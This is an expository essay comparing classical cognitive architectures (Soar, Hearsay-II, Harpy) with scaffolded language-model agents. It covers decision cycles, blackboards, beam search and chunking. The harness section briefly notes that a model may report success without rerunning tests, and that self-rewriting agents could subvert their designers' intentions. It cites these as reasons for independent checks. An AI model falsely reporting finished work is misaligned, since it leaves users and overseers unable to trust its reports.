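# Lessons from Integrated Cognitive Architectures for Scaffolded Language-Model Agents

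## What cognitive architectures and scaffolded agents are

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, processes and control rules meant to support intelligent behaviour across many tasks. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have built such systems since the 1970s, some to explain how people think, others to control robots, fly simulated fighter planes or tutor schoolchildren. Scaffolded agents are more recent. They consist of a large language model and a scaffold, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its records and determines when to call the model again. Both are composite systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from several separately built parts working together.

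In the first definition, "fixed" means that the architecture stays the same while its contents change. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare an architecture to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms are permanent but whose furniture can be moved or replaced. An agent's memory stores are part of its architecture, but the beliefs it holds at a given moment are not. Langley and colleagues also contrast architectures with expert systems, which show skill in one narrow field, because an architecture has to serve many fields without a redesign.

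### Newell's programme

The idea owes much to Allen Newell, who worked in computer science and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. Commenting on a symposium of experimental papers, Newell (1972) complained that psychologists kept settling small either-or questions whose answers never combined into a larger theory. Their theories lacked a control structure, an account of which mental operation runs next and under what conditions. A list of operations without one resembles a programming language that has addition and a sine function but no rules for the order in which to run them. Without a control structure, someone could always suggest another way a subject might have done the task. One of his remedies was to build a single program that would perform many experimental tasks, given the instructions for each.

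Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, borrowed the word "architecture" from computer hardware to describe the mind's "fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". They held that the architecture had to support action in real time, the use of vast knowledge, language, continual learning, life in a social community and even a sense of self. They also argued for an integrated theory, a view that Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* summarizes as "It is one mind that minds them all." They reasoned that almost any complete human act draws on perception, memory, decision and movement together, so a theory of only one of these leaves the others unexamined.

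Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, presented the architecture Soar as an example of a unified theory of cognition and called for rival attempts. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argued that he had not answered the difficulties that beset the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, nor the problem of irrelevant specification. This second problem arises because a running program must specify many details that the theory does not cover, and it is hard to tell which of them produce the result. Engineers face the same problem when a composite system succeeds and they want to know which part was responsible.

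### Memories, rules and the decision cycle

Most architectures divide the work among modules, each with its own job and a defined way of exchanging information with the others. One module might handle vision and another the recall of facts. According to Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, the modules usually read and alter the same memories. Some systems use a blackboard, a shared data structure on which modules post and revise partial solutions. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, compare this method to a group of people completing a jigsaw puzzle.

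Working memory is the limited store of information an agent is using now, such as its current goal and sensor readings. Long-term memory holds what the agent can retrieve when needed, and it comes in three kinds. Semantic memory contains facts, such as a programmer's knowledge that her company's invoices include sales tax. Episodic memory contains events, such as the afternoon last month when an upgrade broke the build. Procedural memory contains skills, such as how to run the tests.

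In many classical systems, procedural memory consists of production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reprints four rules for a thermostat that Newell and Herbert Simon used as an example in 1972. The thermostat stops if the temperature is between 70 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit, turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 and the furnace is off, turns the furnace off if the temperature is above 72 and the furnace is on, and calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater if the temperature is below 32. If the room is at 30 degrees and the furnace is off, two rules match at once, so the system needs the control structure whose absence bothered Newell to choose between them or put them in order.

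The choice happens inside a decision cycle, the repeated loop in which an agent takes in information, chooses a step and carries it out. A production system matches its rules against working memory, selects one match and executes it, which changes working memory and therefore what matches next. Commitment and compilation keep the loop from starting afresh every time. A commitment is a recorded decision to pursue a goal or plan until a stated condition releases it. Compilation turns the results of slow, step-by-step reasoning into a form the agent can use directly, so a system that once searched for an answer can later apply a single new rule. Soar and the architecture ACT-R both do this, by different methods.

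Architectures fill in this outline in very different ways. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate that there are around 300. They studied 84 closely, generally requiring a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers; 49 of these were active at the time. They classified 22 as symbolic, meaning that the system manipulates explicit symbols by rule, and 14 as emergent, meaning that knowledge is spread across a network of simple units. The other 48 were hybrids. Working memory capacity also varies. CHREST holds four items, MDB holds up to twenty, and many architectures have no stated limit.

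The review also gathered over 900 projects built on these architectures, of which more than a third were psychological experiments and nearly a quarter were robotics. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found very little repetition among the experiments. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle and its variants were the only task that even a handful of architectures had reproduced, and those architectures used different human data. The results were still scattered after four decades, although Newell had wanted architectures to make results add up.

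### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. It is stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless someone sends it again. A model on its own can write a plausible patch for a broken program, but it cannot open the program's files or test the patch.

The scaffold, which engineers now often call a harness, supplies what the model lacks. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and lists the coding products Claude Code and Codex among its examples of harnesses. (Benchmark designers use "harness" differently, for the software that runs and grades a test.) *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings; management of what enters and leaves the model's context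 window, the text it can read in one call; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

The usual agent loop derives from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which combines reasoning with action. At step *t* the agent has a context *c_t*, the record of its observations and actions so far, and picks an action *a_t* from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a thought, changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation. It is only added to the context, so that *c_{t+1}* = (*c_t*, *a_t*), and it matters only through its effect on what the model writes afterwards.

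Suppose a programmer types "find and fix the failing test" into a coding agent. The scaffold first builds the model's input. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents one current harness, whose opening prompt covers the agent's identity, notes from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, details of the machine, rules of behaviour and special skills. The scaffold adds the request to this prompt and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns a thought, that running the test suite will show what is broken, and a tool call containing the command to run it. The scaffold extracts the command, checks that the rules permit it, executes it in a sandbox (a closed-off working environment) and appends the output to the context. The output shows that one test failed because an invoice that should total 107.00 came to 100.00.

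The scaffold calls the model again with everything so far. In its thought, the model connects the missing 7.00 with sales tax, and its tool call requests the billing file, which the scaffold fetches. On the third call, the model writes an edit and the scaffold applies it. On the fourth, the model requests another test run, and every test passes. On the fifth, it writes a message to the programmer with no tool call. This harness stops when the model gives an answer instead of acting, so the loop ends. The scaffold also checks the length of the context after every tool result. If the test output had run to thousands of lines, the scaffold would have compacted the record, and the model would have worked from the shorter version from then on.

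Writers on harnesses disagree about how much the scaffold should leave to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model, while the harness handles execution, memory, messages and logs and "does not second-guess model outputs". But the model could have skipped the second test run and simply reported success. Because models do produce such reports, de Macedo requires at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. In this example, a few lines of ordinary code could rerun the tests before the scaffold accepts the report. De Macedo's definition is better for anyone who cares whether a person can rely on the agent.

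ReAct's early results were mixed. With PaLM-540B, a Google model, it beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on a text game of household tasks and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4 per cent, against 29.4 for reasoning without actions. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the HotpotQA failures and attributed 47 per cent to faulty reasoning, which often involved the model getting stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed performance on tasks such as the household game to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, affected the results. This undercuts the claim that interleaved thoughts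 caused the improvement, but not the case for the loop itself, since an agent that acts needs some way of getting observations back to the model.

### The older vocabulary applied to the new agents

Sumers, Yao and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on ReAct, proposed Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), a scheme that describes language agents in terms from cognitive architecture research. It starts from the fact that production systems began as rules for rewriting strings of text. A model call similarly turns a prompt *X* into *X* followed by a continuation *Y*, drawn from a probability distribution over possible continuations. On this view, a language model is a very large production system whose rules are probabilistic and learned.

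| Older term | Counterpart in CoALA | In the failing-test example |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Information that persists across model calls, part of which goes into each prompt | The request, the test output, the billing file |
| Episodic memory | Records of earlier experience | A log of last month's repair |
| Semantic memory | Knowledge about the world and the agent itself | A note on the sales-tax rate |
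| Procedural memory | The model's weights and the agent's code | Skill in Python; the code that applies an edit |
| Decision cycle | Planning by reasoning and retrieval, then execution | One pass through the loop |

CoALA also divides actions into grounding actions, which interact with the outside world (running a shell command, for example), and internal actions. The internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory, reasoning, which updates working memory, and learning, which writes to long-term memory. A full planning stage proposes several actions, evaluates them and selects one. ReAct is much simpler. It has no episodic or semantic memory, and it proposes a single action and takes it. Sumers and colleagues consider learning especially risky when an agent rewrites its own procedures, because this can introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

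*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for reasoning about agent memory, but criticizes it for naming semantic and episodic memory without giving them different rules for how long they last. For example, a tax rate should stand until a new rate replaces it, while the memory of one user's correction yesterday should decay unless the correction becomes a habit. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA also prescribes no formal counterpart to Soar's compilation mechanism and lacks ACT-R's formulas for retrieval. CoALA is therefore best treated as a vocabulary for comparing systems, since it doesn't predict how they will behave.

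### Where the analogy breaks down

A module in a classical architecture typically held narrow knowledge, much of it written by hand. Sumers and colleagues say these architectures became less popular in AI partly because they needed many rules in advance and worked only in domains that logical predicates could describe. Explanation-based learning, a common way for these systems to make general rules out of solved problems, speeds up work on similar problems, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that it does not extend the range of problems a system can handle.

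A language model brings broad learned knowledge to every step. It linked a shortfall of 7.00 on an invoice to sales tax without anyone having written a rule for it. The same model interpreted the error, guessed the cause, wrote the repair and judged the job finished, work that a classical designer would probably have split among several modules. However, nobody can read the model's billions of parameters the way one can read the thermostat's four rules. The model also blurs Newell's distinction between a fixed architecture and its changeable contents, because its weights stay fixed during the task and also hold most of the knowledge.

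Stronger models might in principle take over the scaffold's functions too. Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model that keeps its whole long-term memory in a very long context and simulates its options there, though they thought this unlikely in the near term. Scaffolds have not disappeared yet. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) still lists sandboxes, loop support, compaction and tiers of short- and long-term memory among the components a harness may contain.

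All this limits what an old failure can teach. If a system of the 1980s failed because nobody had written the rule it needed, that is weak evidence about agents today. If it failed because one part acted on another part's outdated result, the evidence is stronger, since a scaffold can pass along outdated results too. Five questions help to separate the two cases, and they suit a simulated fighter pilot of the 1990s as well as a coding agent of 2026:

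- How do the parts share information? A blackboard, a small set of buffers and a single growing text each lose different things.
- What decides the next step: a fixed program, a contest among rules, or the model's own output? And what holds the system to a commitment once it has made one?
- How does the system learn, and does the learning change its facts, its rules, its code or its weights?
- How did its builders test it, on whose tasks, and against what alternative?
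- Who can stop or correct it? Some systems have adjustable autonomy, the ability to vary how much they decide alone and how much they hand to a person. In others a person can only read the log afterwards.

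## Speech understanding in Hearsay-II and Harpy

Between 1971 and 1976 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid several laboratories to build computer systems that could understand connected speech. Two of them, Hearsay-II and Harpy, came from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University. They shared a vocabulary, a grammar and the program that cut sound into labelled segments, but they combined their knowledge of speech in opposite ways. Hearsay-II kept each kind of knowledge in a separate module and chose which module to run next as it processed each sentence. Harpy's builders merged nearly all of the knowledge into one network beforehand. Cognitive architectures have rarely attempted the same task, so comparing these two systems is unusually close to a controlled comparison.

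### The 1971 target

A study group that included Allen Newell set the target in 1971. A system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and through a good microphone, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences and run in a few times real time on a machine that executed 100 million instructions per second, or about 300 million instructions per second of speech (MIPSS). The group gave the project a "moderate chance of success" by 1976.

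The error limit applied to meaning, so a system could get a minor word wrong and still pass. At Carnegie Mellon, the task was to search a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence, with requests such as "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?" A sentence counted as understood if the system produced the same database query that a perfect transcript would have given.

Connected speech is hard to recognize partly because uncertainties about individual words multiply. A system that cannot distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", has four versions of "tell Bob rings" to consider. Knowledge of grammar or of the topic can eliminate some of them, but the system has to apply that knowledge before the number of candidates becomes unmanageable.

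The Carnegie Mellon group built a series of systems that it expected to throw away. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, the group's leader, Reddy, counted 10 to 15 major design decisions with 3 to 10 feasible options each, and concluded that nobody could judge an option except as part of a working system. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, already had separate modules and a blackboard. It got 69 per cent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, built by James Baker by 1974, put all its knowledge into a network of states with a probability on each transition, and searched every path. It cut the error to 51 per cent but ran five to ten times more slowly than Hearsay-I.

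Hearsay-II developed the ideas of Hearsay-I. Harpy drew on both Hearsay-I and Dragon, and according to Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, it came out of a systematic comparison of the two. Lowerre kept Dragon's network, dropped the transition probabilities and searched only a few of the best paths at a time.

### How Hearsay-II worked

The modules in Hearsay-II, called knowledge sources, communicated through the blackboard instead of calling one another. Each entry was a hypothesis that a particular unit, such as the word FELDMAN, occupied a particular stretch of the recording. Each hypothesis had a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The blackboard had a level for each kind of unit: acoustic measurements at the bottom, then segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases, with the database query at the top. Links connected each hypothesis to the lower-level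 ones that supported it, so two competing phrases could share a word without the system having to identify it twice.

A module consisted of a condition and an action. The condition was a program that looked for a pattern on the blackboard, such as a new syllable. When it found one, it passed the scheduler the relevant hypotheses and a rough description of what the action would probably add. The scheduler calculated a priority for every waiting task, often more than 200 of them, and ran the one with the highest priority. Priority depended partly on the ratings and lengths of the hypotheses involved and on the quality of existing hypotheses in the same part of the sentence. The designers called this opportunistic problem solving, because the system worked wherever the evidence looked best at that moment.

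*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) traces how the system processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The first modules cut the sound into segments, compared each segment with 98 speech-sound templates, grouped the segments into syllables and looked up words that contained those syllables. They put 90 words on the blackboard, of which four were correct: ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN. The modules missed ANY and FEIGENBAUM.

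Another module then looked for short runs of words, called islands, from which to build outwards. It used a table that recorded, for every ordered pair of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary, whether the second could ever follow the first. It could in only 1.7 per cent of pairs. The table was cruder than the full grammar, but applying it took less than 1 per cent of the processing time. The module produced four islands: ARE at the start of the sentence (rated 97), AND FELDMAN at the end (90), EIGHT (85) and SHAW AND MARVIN (75). The parser checked them against the full grammar and accepted all four as legal fragments.

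Next the system tried to extend the islands. After ARE the grammar allowed 292 words, and an acoustic check eliminated 277. The highest-rated of the remaining 15 was REDDY, at 85. The correct word, ANY, had only 65, so the system would have gone wrong if it had just taken the best next word. Instead of committing to REDDY, the scheduler moved on to the other islands. EIGHT could not be extended successfully. Before AND FELDMAN the grammar allowed 100 words, of which 24 survived the acoustic check, and FEIGENBAUM was rated highest at 80. That was lower than REDDY's 85, but FEIGENBAUM covered much more of the recording, and the scheduler gave weight to length.

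From there the system worked backwards through the sentence. It chose BY (rated 80) over ABOUT (75) as the word before FEIGENBAUM. ANY was already on the blackboard from the earlier work on ARE, and it fitted before BY. ANY was also the last word of the phrase ARE ANY, so the module that joined words to phrases merged the two phrases into a complete sentence rated 85.

The scheduler's method did not guarantee that the first complete sentence would be the best, so the search continued. A stopping module discarded several dozen rivals that were unlikely to beat the new sentence. The system pursued a few others, including one that began ARE REDDY CITED BY, but none led to a better sentence. It then accepted the correct sentence and produced an instruction to narrow the current list of documents to those by Feigenbaum and Feldman. The process took 39 steps. Evidence from the end of the sentence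 had led the system to choose a word near the beginning even though a rival word sounded more likely. The blackboard was meant to allow this sort of cooperation.

### How Harpy worked

A program compiled Harpy's grammar, pronunciation dictionary and word-boundary rules into one large network. It first turned the grammar into a network of words in which each route from start to finish was a sentence. It then replaced every word with a graph of its possible pronunciations. Where two words met, it applied juncture rules, which describe how neighbouring words change each other's sounds, as when "did you" becomes "didja". For the same 1,011 words and grammar that Hearsay-II used, the network had 15,000 nodes, each labelled with an expected sound. Compilation took 13 hours on a PDP-10 computer but had to be done only once for each language.

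To recognize a sentence, Harpy looked for the route through the network that best matched the recording. It took the segments one at a time, from left to right. Let *m_i*(*n*) be the score for matching segment *i* with node *n*. The score of the best route that reaches node *n* at segment *i* is then

*S_i*(*n*) = *m_i*(*n*) + best *S_{i−1}*(*p*),

where *p* ranges over the surviving nodes that lead to *n*. After each segment Harpy found the best score overall and dropped every node whose score fell short of it by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose that higher scores are better, the threshold is 10 and the best route has a score of 80. A route with 72 survives and a route with 65 does not.

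This method is called beam search. The beam has no fixed number of routes. Harpy kept every route that scored close to the best, so it slowed down when many scored about equally and sped up when one was well ahead. It typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the network. In a case like ARE REDDY against ARE ANY, Harpy would carry both routes forward as long as both stayed within the threshold, and later sounds would decide between them. It needed no scheduler and never had to backtrack.

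Two other systems in the programme lay between these extremes. In HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), built by the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, modules called each other directly, and the scheduler contained specific information about each one. With this design, HWIM could guarantee that the first complete sentence it found was the highest-rated one it would ever find. Its builders also calibrated the modules' ratings against test data and combined them by Bayes' theorem, while Hearsay-II used ad hoc formulas. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) centralized control even further, but its system never became fully operational with a large vocabulary.

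### The results of September 1976

Erman and colleagues reprint the final figures for the four systems that ran on real speech. The fourth came from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The "choices" column gives the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point, a rough measure of how hard the language was.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Choices | Semantic error | MIPSS |
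|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II, simpler grammar | 22 | 1 | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | 22 | 1 | 46 | 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the target, and it used less than a tenth of the computation allowed. HWIM and the SDC system handled much less constrained languages, so their error rates are poor evidence about their architectures. The useful comparison is between Harpy and Hearsay-II on the simpler grammar.

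Even there, 22 sentences is a small sample. Hearsay-II's 9 per cent error rate means it misunderstood two of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 1 to 29 per cent, which includes Harpy's 5 per cent. The threefold difference in computation is more reliable, as is the difference in getting every word right. Harpy had 91 per cent sentence accuracy, according to *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary report of the programme's steering committee. Hearsay-II got 73 per cent of its test sentences right word for word.

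Reddy gives different figures for Hearsay-II: 16 per cent semantic error on the grammar it shared with Harpy and 26 per cent on a more complex one. These come from about 100 utterances in the training data, whereas the 9 per cent comes from 22 sentences that were new to the system. Systems usually do better on the data their builders used to develop them, so the higher error on the training data is odd. The low error on the 22 new sentences may have been luck. The larger sample is probably the better guide, and it makes Harpy's lead in accuracy more convincing than the official table does. The table's 26 per cent may also come from the training data, since it matches Reddy's number and no whole number of errors out of 22 gives 26 per cent.

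### When opportunistic control helped

To test its scheduler, the Hearsay-II team compared opportunistic scheduling with a version that ran every applicable module in each round, in no particular order. The opportunistic version had a word error rate of 29 per cent, against 48 per cent for the other, and took less than half the processing time. In a second experiment, the team compared building out from islands anywhere in the sentence with working from left to right. The island method had an error rate of 33 per cent, against 53 per cent for left to right, and took 70 per cent as much time on sentences that both versions recognized. The team ran these tests with various vocabularies and at various stages of development, so the error rates cannot be compared with the final results, but the advantage within each experiment is large.

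Other laboratories, however, found that starting from islands did worse than some forms of left-to-right search. At SRI, Paxton's *Experiments in Speech Understanding System Control* (1976) tested combinations of four control choices, including whether to start from islands, on 60 simulated utterances. Bolt Beranek and Newman also found that the island method did worse in HWIM. Erman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the other laboratories starting from single words, while Hearsay-II started from sequences of several words, whose ratings were much more reliable. Single-word islands also did badly when the Hearsay-II team tried them.

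This fits the results of the first complete version of Hearsay-II, which ran in January 1976. It used opportunistic control at every level, from sound segments up to phrases, and got about 10 per cent of sentences right with a vocabulary of only 250 words. Erman and Lesser (1978) explain in *Hearsay-II* that the ratings of segments, syllables and single words were not accurate enough to guide the search. Even in the September version, the first pass found only about 75 per cent of the spoken words. On average, a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth among the 20 or so wrong ones that competed for the same stretch of sound. A scheduler that follows such ratings will spend much of its time on mistakes.

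The team therefore gave up opportunism at the lower levels. The new version produced all the segments, then all the syllables, then a selection of words, in a fixed order. Opportunistic control began only once there were word sequences to work with. By September the system understood about 90 per cent of its test sentences, with four times the vocabulary. The change in control cannot explain all of the improvement, because the team had also replaced almost every module in the meantime.

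Erman and Lesser add that even reliable ratings justify this kind of control only if there are a great many alternatives or if each one takes a lot of computation to examine. Otherwise it is simpler to examine them all.

### What the blackboard cost

The team also moved a lot of work off the blackboard. The parser had originally stored its partial analyses there, and a version with its own private data structure ran about 100 times faster. Checking whether a predicted word matched the sound had taken 10 to 100 module runs, each leaving results on the blackboard for the next, but took one run in the September version. The blackboard's uniform format made it easy for programmers to add modules and inspect their output, but detailed calculation there was slow.

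Choosing what to do next took little time by comparison. Monitoring the blackboard for changes took about 4 per cent of a run, and maintaining the queue of tasks took another 5 to 7 per cent.

A more serious problem was that each hypothesis carried information mainly about itself. The scheduler could look up a word's rating, but it could not easily find out which candidate sentences depended on that word or what checks they still needed. Three waiting tasks might all concern the same sentence, and the scheduler could not easily detect this. The modules were also slightly less independent than the designers had hoped. A control module that needed more word hypotheses in one part of the recording had to have some information about which other module would produce them. Erman and Lesser proposed a separate kind of blackboard entry for such requests, but the team never implemented it.

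Hearsay-II's blackboard tolerated outdated information better than expected. The designers wanted the modules to run in parallel, which risks one module acting on a value that another has just changed. At first they prevented this by locking parts of the blackboard. In a simulation of an early version without the grammar modules, locking limited the effective gain from parallel processing to a factor of between four and six. Without locks, the gain rose to a factor of fourteen and accuracy did not suffer. Outdated information did little harm because a change on the blackboard usually triggered the affected module again, and it recalculated its result from the new value.

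### Why Harpy won

Erman and colleagues give three reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy. First, compilation made the search so efficient that Harpy could keep unpromising paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right sentence because of a few badly matched segments. Hearsay-II had to prune sooner. Second, some of Hearsay-II's knowledge was weaker, especially its rules about how sounds change between words. They consider this a historical accident, since Hearsay-II could have used Harpy's juncture rules. Third, Harpy's builders had tested and tuned it much more thoroughly. They had settled its structure earlier, while Hearsay-II went through a major redesign in the programme's last year.

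The first reason is architectural, the second is not, and the third is partly architectural because Harpy's low running costs helped make so much testing possible. Nobody reports running Hearsay-II with Harpy's juncture rules, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap came from the rules and how much from the search. Reddy's view of Hearsay-I suggests that the rules mattered a good deal. He thought in retrospect that even Hearsay-I's organization would have met ARPA's target with the knowledge of speech sounds that the group had by the end.

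The two systems were also more alike than they look. To rate a word, Hearsay-II compared the recording with a network of that word's possible pronunciations, a procedure Erman and colleagues describe as a miniature Harpy. Hearsay-II therefore relied on compiled knowledge within a word, and differed from Harpy in how it put words together.

Erman and colleagues describe the choice as between interpreted and compiled knowledge. A system that interprets its knowledge chooses among possible actions while solving each problem. This takes time, and they thought it worthwhile only when nobody had an adequate fixed procedure for the task. Once somebody finds such a procedure, it makes sense to compile it and run it directly. Harpy's builders compiled its knowledge before the system processed any speech, whereas Soar forms new rules as it runs. Erman and colleagues accepted that Harpy's design was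 excellent for a small, tightly constrained language.

The objection to Harpy was that it could not easily take in new kinds of knowledge. Its builders had to express everything as a change to the network, usually by replacing a node with a more detailed graph. That worked for pronunciation and juncture rules, and they managed to add the expected length of each sound. It is harder to see how they would have added an expectation based on what the user had asked two questions earlier, which Hearsay-II could leave to a separate module that tracked the conversation. Harpy also had to match every recording to some route in its network. If a speaker said something outside the grammar, it could at best return the nearest sentence inside it. Reddy says that Hearsay-II aimed to respond sensibly in such cases.

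The size of the network was another worry, since both the network and the time to compile it grew quickly as the language became more complex. Reddy was less concerned. His group already had a version that kept the network on secondary storage and fetched pieces as needed, and it was about as fast and accurate as Harpy on a larger machine.

### What happened to speech recognition afterwards

For the next few decades, the most successful speech recognizers resembled Harpy and Dragon much more than Hearsay-II. Statistical pattern recognition and beam search became dominant, although Ney and Ortmanns (1999), in *Dynamic Programming Search for Continuous Speech Recognition*, recall that around 1980 a number of experts expected progress to come from getting rid of such "primitive techniques". They quote Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist who reviewed the ARPA programme, as saying that searching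 a graph of expected sounds might strike a specialist as naive and foolish, but worked very well if the graph contained the right phonetic details.

By 1999 the standard method was to choose the word sequence *w* that maximizes

Pr(*w*) × Pr(*x* | *w*),

where *x* is the sequence of measurements taken from the sound. The first factor is the language model, which gives the probability that someone would say those words at all. The second comes from an acoustic model and a pronunciation dictionary, and gives the probability of those sounds if someone did say them. A beam search applied all of this knowledge at once. Ney and Ortmanns report experiments with a vocabulary of 64,000 words.

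Unlike Harpy, these recognizers learned their probabilities from data. Harpy's builders had removed the transition probabilities from Dragon's network, and later researchers put probabilities back. They also replaced the handwritten grammar with a language model that counted short sequences of words to estimate how likely each word was after the previous one or two. Recognizers could then handle sentences that no grammar writer had foreseen, which answered much of the Hearsay-II team's objection.

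The acoustic model, the dictionary and the language model were still separate parts. During the 2010s researchers began to train single neural networks to turn sound directly into text, an approach called end-to-end recognition. These networks learn much of what engineers had written down about phonemes and pronunciation, though many of these systems still use a beam search to choose their output. A researcher could print out Hearsay-II's blackboard and see exactly why the system had chosen ANY over REDDY, but an end-to-end model leaves no comparable record.

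For turning speech into text, combining all the evidence in one score and delaying decisions, as Harpy did, proved better than having separate modules make early decisions and reconciling them afterwards. But Harpy's method of writing knowledge by hand and compiling it into a network did not last. Later systems got much further because they could learn from large amounts of recorded speech and text.

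The implications are less clear for tasks where nobody has a good procedure or enough examples to learn from. Erman and colleagues had said that compiled methods would become more attractive as knowledge of a problem improved, and this happened in speech recognition. They thought the blackboard's future lay with less well-understood problems, and by 1980 researchers had applied it to protein crystallography, image understanding and planning. It has since reappeared in teams of language-model agents. Developers of coding agents face much the same choice as the Carnegie Mellon group did when they decide whether to leave a skill in the scaffold or train it into the model's weights.

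## Problem solving and learned rules in Soar

Soar is a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It stores its skills as production rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar searches for an answer and saves the result as a new rule. Unlike the speech recognizer Harpy, which compiled its knowledge in advance, a Soar agent keeps compiling new rules for as long as it runs. It has to check each new rule against its situation repeatedly, and this checking sometimes takes longer than the search the rule was meant to replace.

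### The decision cycle and the impasse

Soar's cycle has five phases: input, propose, select, apply and output. Input puts the agent's perceptions into working memory. In the propose phase, rules add detail to the description of the situation and suggest operators, which are steps the agent could take. Rules also attach preferences to the operators, such as "acceptable", "better than that one", "best" or "reject". A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules apply it by changing working memory, and the output phase sends any commands to the robot or simulator. All the rules that match in the propose phase fire, so Soar chooses between operators rather than between rules, as the thermostat did.

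*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2025) illustrates the cycle with the puzzle of measuring one litre of water using a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug. Both jugs start empty, written as the state (0, 0). Rules propose operators for filling, emptying and pouring. If filling the five-litre jug has the highest preference, Soar selects it, and an apply rule changes the state to (5, 0). In the next cycle, Soar can consider pouring from the five-litre jug into the three-litre jug.

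Often the preferences do not single out one operator. Soar treats this as an impasse and classifies it by its cause. A tie means several operators are acceptable and nothing ranks them. A conflict means the preferences contradict one another. A no-change impasse means no rule has proposed anything, or Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. In each case Soar opens a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse. It works on the substate with the same cycle and the same rules, and may reach another impasse there and open a further substate. Once the substate produces the missing preference or change, Soar returns the result to the parent state and continues with the original problem.

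Suppose a robot arm is holding block A. Blocks B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. Rules propose two operators, putting A on B and putting A on C. Both are acceptable and no rule ranks them, so there is a tie. In the resulting substate, the agent tries each operator on an internal copy of the scene. Putting A on B achieves the goal there, so a rule rates that operator a success. Another rule turns the rating into a preference in the parent state that marks the operator as best. This breaks the tie, and the arm puts A on B.

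Soar now learns from the episode by chunking, which Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, presented as a general learning mechanism. Chunking traces the result back through the rules that produced it. The preference came from the success rating. The rating came from comparing the imagined scene with the goal, and the imagined scene came from the proposed operator. The rating and the imagined scene existed only in the substate, so chunking leaves them out. The operator and the goal were already in the parent state, so they become the conditions of the new rule. Soar also replaces the particular blocks with variables:

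*If an operator would put block x on block y, and the goal includes x on y, then mark that operator as best.*

The next time the arm holds block D and could put it on E or F, this rule fires in the propose phase and there is no impasse. Block C does not appear in the rule because the success rating did not depend on it.

The same rule can do harm in a larger problem. If the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the arm is again holding A, the rule recommends putting A on B at once. The arm will then have to take A off before it can move B. Tambe and Rosenbloom describe this kind of loss in *On the Masking Effect*, where a learned rule supplies a solution and the agent misses a better one that its original search could have found. Chunking adds rules but never deletes or edits them, and a Soar agent cannot inspect its own rules, so an unhelpful one stays in memory.

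### Minton's measurements of the utility problem

A learned rule saves time only when it applies, but the agent has to test it either way. Steven Minton, who worked on a planning program called PRODIGY at Carnegie Mellon, named the resulting slowdown the utility problem. If a rule saves *s* seconds when it applies, applies in a fraction *f* of tests and takes *m* seconds to test, its average benefit per test is

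*u* = *fs* − *m*.

If a rule saves 2 seconds when it applies, applies once in 100 tests, and takes 0.05 seconds to test, its average benefit per test is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 seconds, so PRODIGY would be faster without it.

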